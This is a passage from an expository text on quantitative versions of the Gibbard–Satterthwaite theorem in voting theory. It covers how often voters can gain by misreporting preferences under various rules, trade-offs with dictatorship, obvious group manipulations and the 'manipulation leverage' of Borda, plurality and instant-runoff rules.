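Influence counts every change a voter can make to the result, while manipulation power counts only changes the voter wants and can make by lying. A dictator therefore has the greatest possible influence but no manipulation power.

Friedgut and colleagues prove that there are positive constants C and C′, which do not depend on the number of voters, with the following property. Suppose a rule for three alternatives differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles, and each alternative wins with probability at least ε. Then

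M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ Cε⁶

If the rule is also neutral, the sum is at least C′ε².

So if the sum is small enough, either the rule almost always elects one particular voter's favourite or some alternative almost never wins. The second can happen even when the rule respects unanimity. Suppose 101 voters hold a majority vote between a and b, and the winner is elected unless every voter prefers c to it, in which case c is elected. This rule never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another. A voter can manipulate it only if the other 100 all prefer c to a or all prefer c to b, so fewer than one profile in 10²⁷ is manipulable. The rule can treat all voters alike and still be almost strategy-proof because c almost never wins.

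### From few manipulations to few cycles

The proof turns a rule with few manipulations into a pairwise rule with few cycles, to which the quantitative version of Arrow's theorem applies.

The first step is to show that if manipulation is rare, voters' opinions of c have little effect on the choice between a and b. Friedgut and colleagues consider two random profiles that agree on each voter's preference between a and b. They show that the probability that a wins in the first and b wins in the second is at most six times the sum of the manipulation powers.

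To see why, fix each voter's preference between a and b. Each voter can still put c above both, between them or below both. Suppose a wins, but another alternative wins once one voter lowers c. Then a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. If the old ranking put the new winner above a, a voter who truly holds it gains by submitting the new one. If it put a above the new winner, the new ranking does too, because lowering c cannot move anything above a. A voter who truly holds the new ranking then gains by submitting the old one.

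If nobody can ever manipulate the rule and a wins, a must keep winning as the voters lower c one at a time, until c is last on every ballot. The same holds for b. So a cannot win for some positions of c and b for others, because both would then have to win when c is last on every ballot. When manipulation is rare but possible, an inequality that T. E. Harris proved in 1960 replaces this argument. It implies that if a and b each win for a large share of the positions of c, lowering c must change the winner in many cases, so there must be many manipulations.

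The next step is to build a pairwise rule, G, in much the same way as in Nisan's argument about independence. G ranks a above b if a wins more often than b across all profiles in which each voter ranks a and b as they do now. This depends only on how voters rank those two alternatives, so G satisfies independence. If the actual winner is the more frequent winner in both of its pairs, G ranks it above both other alternatives, and there is no cycle. A cycle can therefore occur only where the actual winner is the less frequent winner in some pair.

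Such profiles are rare, but the argument bounds their probability only by the square root of the probability that two random profiles with the same preferences between a and b elect a and b in that order. Suppose that for some set of voters' preferences between a and b, a and b each win 1 percent of the time and c wins otherwise. Two random profiles with those preferences then elect a and b in that order with probability 1 in 10,000, although b wins 1 time in 100. In general, if the manipulation powers sum to s, G produces a cycle with probability at most 3√(6s).

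It remains to apply the quantitative Arrow theorem to G. If s is small, cycles are rare, so G must be close to a rule that never produces one. If G nearly always copies one voter's ranking, the original rule nearly always elects that voter's favourite. If G nearly always puts a first or nearly always puts it last, the original rule nearly always or almost never elects a. The theorem's assumptions exclude all of these. (G could also be close to a reversed dictatorship, but then the original rule would usually elect one voter's last choice, and that voter could easily manipulate it.)

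G is therefore at a distance of roughly ε from every cycle-free rule, so by Keller's bound it produces cycles with probability at least a constant times ε³. This probability is at most 3√(6s), so s is at least a constant times ε⁶. For neutral rules, Kalai's bound is proportional to ε, so s is at least a constant times ε².

The constant C is far too small to give useful numbers, because it comes from the tiny constant in Keller's theorem. The argument gives better numbers for particular rules. Under plurality rule with a large electorate, G is essentially pairwise majority voting, which produces cycles 8.8 percent of the time. The manipulation powers must then sum to at least (0.088/3)²/6, or about 0.00014.

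### Four or more alternatives

A voter has only five false ballots to try when there are three alternatives, but more than 2 × 10¹⁸ when there are 20. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed using this difficulty to prevent manipulation. Even if a lie that helps a voter always exists somewhere, voters may tell the truth if finding one takes too much computation. The three constructed a rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. But an NP-hard problem can still be easy in most cases.

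Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, studied how often a lie exists and how often a random one works. They considered neutral rules with n voters and m alternatives, where m is at least four, that differ from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles. They proved two bounds:

- The probability that some voter can manipulate at a random profile is at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰).
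- If we choose a random profile and a random voter, then randomly rearrange four neighbouring alternatives on that voter's ballot, the voter gains with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴).

With 100 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10⁻³¹ for a manipulable profile and 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for a random attempt. The second is smaller because an attempt can fail even at a manipulable profile, by picking the wrong voter or the wrong rearrangement. Rearranging only four adjacent alternatives limits this reduction, because there are 24 ways to do it at any place on the ballot, however many alternatives there are, while the number of complete ballots grows faster than exponentially with the number of alternatives.

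Both bounds are tiny, but they shrink only polynomially as n and m grow. The exact theorem guarantees only a single manipulable profile, whose probability shrinks much faster and is already about 10⁻¹³⁸ for 100 voters and four alternatives. Under the polynomial bounds, repeated guessing will find a manipulation in a number of attempts that also grows polynomially, so computational difficulty cannot keep every manipulation under these rules from being found.

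The proof does not use Arrow's theorem. It treats profiles as points and links two of them if they differ in one voter's ballot. The rule then divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Majority voting between two alternatives has a long border between its regions but cannot be manipulated, so a long border alone does not imply manipulation. Isaksson and colleagues show that many links cross the border between the regions of two alternatives, say a and b, and that many cross the border between those of c and d. They then construct paths from one border to the other that always follow a border. Where a path changes borders, at least three alternatives can win within a few changes of ballots, so the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a manipulation nearby. Most of the proof is spent showing that not too many paths lead to the same manipulation.

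### Rules that are not neutral

Neutrality is a natural requirement for an election, but it conflicts with treating all voters alike. Suppose three voters hold Condorcet's rankings. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, we get the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that treats voters alike must elect the same alternative as before. A neutral rule must rename the winner too, electing b if it elected a before, so no rule can do both. Most rules in use treat voters alike when they break ties, so they are not exactly neutral.

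Some rules also favour certain alternatives for good reason. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, give the example of a program that combines the results of several search engines but must not put an adult site first when a child is searching. Ineligible candidates can also stay on the ballot, as in New York's 2010 state senate elections, where a dead man received 828 votes.

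Mossel and Rácz remove the assumption of neutrality and cover any number of alternatives from three upwards. They measure a rule's distance from the rules that nobody can manipulate, which come in two kinds:

- One voter chooses the winner from a fixed set of alternatives. (If the set has only one member, the winner is always the same.)
- The rule can elect exactly two alternatives, and extra support never hurts either of them.

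If a rule differs from all of these on at least a fraction ε of profiles, the probability that a random profile is manipulable is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶)

Random rearrangements of four neighbouring alternatives succeed with a slightly smaller probability, at least ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷).

Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best exponents, and for small electorates their bound adds nothing to the exact theorem. With 100 voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.1, their bound is about 10⁻²⁶⁷, while the exact theorem already guarantees at least one manipulable profile, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸. The new bound becomes the better one only at about 400 voters. It matters because it shows that the guaranteed amount of manipulation shrinks like a power of the number of voters rather than exponentially, even for rules that favour some alternatives.

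Stronger assumptions give better lower bounds on the probability of manipulation. Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Procaccia considered rules for two voters that never elect an alternative if both voters prefer the same other alternative to it. Friedgut and colleagues report that Dobzinski and Procaccia proved that if such a rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles, a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε/m⁸, where m is the number of alternatives. With four alternatives and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.5 in a million.

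Unanimity is a weak condition in large electorates, but Mossel and Rácz point out that it is very strong for two voters. Two voters share a favourite fairly often, so every alternative must win with probability at least 1/m². This prevents a rule from becoming almost strategy-proof by almost never electing more than two alternatives, as the rule for 101 voters did. Requiring unanimity also makes the result harder to extend to more voters. Fixing all but two ballots, an obvious approach, gives a two-voter rule that need not respect unanimity, because the full rule has to respect only agreement among all the voters.

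### How common is manipulation?

Under plurality rule, a single voter can gain by lying only when the leading alternatives are tied or one vote apart. With three alternatives and 10,000 voters, some voter can manipulate at about 1.5 percent of profiles. At each of these profiles, the voters who can manipulate are those who rank the trailing alternative first and the runner-up second, about a sixth of the electorate. Any one voter can therefore manipulate at only about one profile in 400. With a million voters, this falls to about one in 4,000, because the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters.

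The theorems show that manipulation is not negligible, meaning that its probability does not shrink exponentially. They do not show that it is common, and under some rules it is not. They also do not show that many voters have opportunities to manipulate. If three members of a large electorate decide everything by plurality rule, the voters' manipulation powers still sum to 2/27, but every other voter's power is zero.

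For plurality rule among all the voters, however, the true sum with 10,000 voters is about 8, far above the 0.00014 that the proof guarantees, because so many voters can gain at the same profiles. Friedgut and colleagues leave open how small the largest manipulation power can be. For fixed ε, their theorem guarantees that some voter has at least a constant divided by n. The guarantee cannot be better than a constant divided by √n, because no voter has more power than that under plurality rule.

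All these figures assume that every profile is equally likely. No such theorem could hold for every distribution of votes, since the only profiles that occur might be ones where manipulation is impossible. Nurmi, in *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences*, regards this as the main problem with using the share of manipulable profiles to choose a voting rule. He also points out that a profile counts as manipulable if a voter can gain by lying while everyone else's votes stay the same. Other voters who suspect a lie may lie too, so manipulation can be possible without being likely.

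### How much a liar gains

Manipulation would matter less if it never improved the result much for the person who lied. Nurmi gives an example where the improvement is as large as possible. Seventeen voters use a runoff between the two alternatives with the most first places:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 5 | c, a, b |
| 4 | b, c, a |

If everyone is honest, a meets c in the runoff and c wins by nine votes to eight. If the two voters in the second row put b first instead, a meets b and b wins by 11 votes to six. This replaces the two voters' last choice, c, with b, but they have to coordinate. If all eight voters with their ranking put b first, b wins without a runoff, with 12 of the 17 first places.

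### Dictatorial or manipulable

The theorems so far give a minimum amount of manipulation for a rule at a given distance from dictatorship. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, finds an exact trade-off for "tops-only" rules, which use only the voters' first choices. He calls a profile dictatorial if no voter whose favourite loses can change the winner by changing their ballot. He calls a profile manipulable if some voter could gain from a false ballot, possibly after we reorder the alternatives below that voter's true first choice.

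Under a tops-only rule, every profile is either manipulable or dictatorial, but not both. If a profile is not dictatorial, some voter whose favourite has lost can change the winner from x to y. We can rearrange this voter's true ranking, if necessary, to put y above x without changing the first choice. The rule uses only first choices, so x still wins, and the voter now gains by changing the winner to y. The profile is therefore manipulable. Conversely, at a dictatorial profile, the only voters who can change the winner already have their favourite, so nobody can gain. A tops-only rule with fewer manipulable profiles than another therefore has more dictatorial ones.

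The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows. Bonifacio shows that if a strategy-proof rule elects any alternative that everyone ranks first, it is tops-only and never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another. Such a rule has no manipulable profiles, so all its profiles are dictatorial. With two voters, the rule must then be a dictatorship. The winner is always one of their favourites, so if neither voter is a dictator, voter 2 prevails at some profile and voter 1 prevails at another. A third profile combines voter 1's ballot from the first with voter 2's ballot from the second. When the favourites on these two ballots differ, one voter prevails. If it is voter 1, voter 2 could change the winner by returning to their ballot from the first profile. If it is voter 2, voter 1 could change the winner by returning to their ballot from the second. In both cases the third profile is not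 dictatorial, which is a contradiction. Bonifacio deals separately with the case where the favourites coincide and extends the result to more voters by merging two voters into one.

The trade-off counts profiles, though, and does not measure how unequally a rule divides power. Under plurality rule with three voters and three alternatives, a profile is dictatorial whenever at least two voters have the same favourite, because the third cannot change the result. This happens at 168 of the 216 profiles, or 78 percent, although all three voters have equal power. The share approaches 100 percent as the electorate grows, because one ballot hardly ever changes the result. A large share of dictatorial profiles can therefore mean that no single voter has much influence. The trade-off identifies a dictator only if every profile is dictatorial and the rule respects unanimity. Unanimity is needed because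 a rule that always elects the same alternative also has only dictatorial profiles.

### Lies that a group can recognise

A voter who wants to manipulate usually has to know how others will vote. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, consider groups that lack this information. The members know one another's preferences and can coordinate their ballots. They also know which alternatives could still win after they submit any given set of ballots, but not what the outsiders will do. A joint lie is an obvious manipulation if at least one of the following is true:

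- Honest voting could elect an alternative that every member likes less than anything the lie could elect.
- The lie could elect an alternative that every member likes more than anything honest voting could elect.

Obvious manipulation is a narrower kind of manipulation, but ruling it out for every group can still require a dictator. Arribillaga and colleagues prove this for tops-only rules that can elect any of at least three alternatives.

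They also show how close a rule can come to full immunity without a dictator. Under their override rule, voter 1's favourite wins unless all the other voters rank the same different alternative first. With n voters, this rule is immune to obvious manipulation by groups of up to n − 2. A group that leaves out voter 1 and one other person cannot guarantee anything, because any alternative wins if those two both vote for it. Groups of this size that include voter 1 have no obvious manipulation either.

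The n − 1 voters other than voter 1 can manipulate as a group. Suppose some of them rank b first, the rest rank c first, and all rank a last. If they vote honestly, a wins if voter 1 votes for it. If they all vote for b, b is certain to win. They all prefer b to a, so even without knowing anything about voter 1's ballot, they can see that voting together for b protects them from their worst outcome.

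The override rule is just short of dictatorial. A tops-only rule has a dictator if it never elects an alternative when everyone prefers another and is immune to groups of up to n − 1 voters. Plurality rule protects only against groups of fewer than half the voters, because a group of half or more can match or outvote the rest. Concentrating power in one voter thus protects a rule against much larger groups than plurality does.

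Under impartial culture, the override rule is also close to dictatorship in the earlier sense. With ten voters and three alternatives, the other nine overrule voter 1 at about one profile in 10,000. An individual can manipulate only by joining eight others who already agree, which is possible at one profile in 2,187. But a voter who ranks voter 1's favourite last and the others' choice second can move the winner from last place to second in their own ranking, however many alternatives there are. So a rule can be close to dictatorship and still allow large gains from lying.

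Without a unanimity requirement, a voting rule can be immune to groups of up to n − 1 voters and still give all voters equal power. Suppose we number three alternatives 0, 1 and 2, add up the numbers of the voters' first choices, and elect the alternative whose number is the remainder after dividing by 3. A group that leaves out even one voter can never rule out a result, because that voter can produce any winner. But if three voters all vote for alternative 1, the sum is 3 and alternative 0 wins. Requiring rules to respect unanimous preferences excludes this one and leaves only dictatorships.

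Rules that use complete rankings can sometimes do better. Arribillaga and colleagues show that with four voters and three alternatives, no group has an obvious manipulation under the Borda rule, even though the rule respects unanimity and treats all voters alike. But for any other combination of at least three voters and at least three alternatives, every rule that always elects an alternative with more than half the first places gives some group an obvious manipulation.

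### How many votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how powerful a lie can be instead of counting opportunities to lie. A rule's manipulation leverage is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to guarantee a result at least as good for that voter as their best lie.

One of their examples, here with 13 voters, shows how much the rule matters:

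| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b, c, d |
| Voter 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 others | b, c, d, a |
| 3 others | c, d, a, b |
| 5 others | d, c, b, a |

Under the Borda rule, with 3 points for first place, d beats c by 27 points to 26. Voter 1 prefers c to d and can make c win by dishonestly moving it to the top of the ballot, which gives c 2 more points. Two extra copies of voter 1's honest ballot would have the same effect on the gap between c and d, since each gives c 1 point and d none.

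Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. It also elects d if everyone is honest and c if voter 1 puts c first. But adding copies of voter 1's honest ballot strengthens a, which does not help c directly. If ties go against voter 1, it takes 12 copies to prevent d from winning, and by then a majority of voters rank a first.

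| Rule | Leverage with n voters and m alternatives | With 1,001 voters and 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality rule | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 1,000 |

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters alike and can elect any alternative can improve on the Borda rule for every size of electorate. Any upper bound on such a rule's leverage that holds for all electorate sizes must be at least m − 2. A dictatorship has a leverage of zero, since the dictator has no need to lie and nobody else can change the result. Equal treatment therefore makes some manipulability unavoidable, and this minimum rises with the number of alternatives.

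A rule with low leverage may still offer many opportunities to lie. Nurmi describes studies by Fuad Aleskerov and Eldeniz Kurbanov that compared rules for three alternatives by counting manipulable profiles. With few voters, the Borda rule was among the most manipulable, even though no lie under it is worth more than one extra vote when there are three alternatives.
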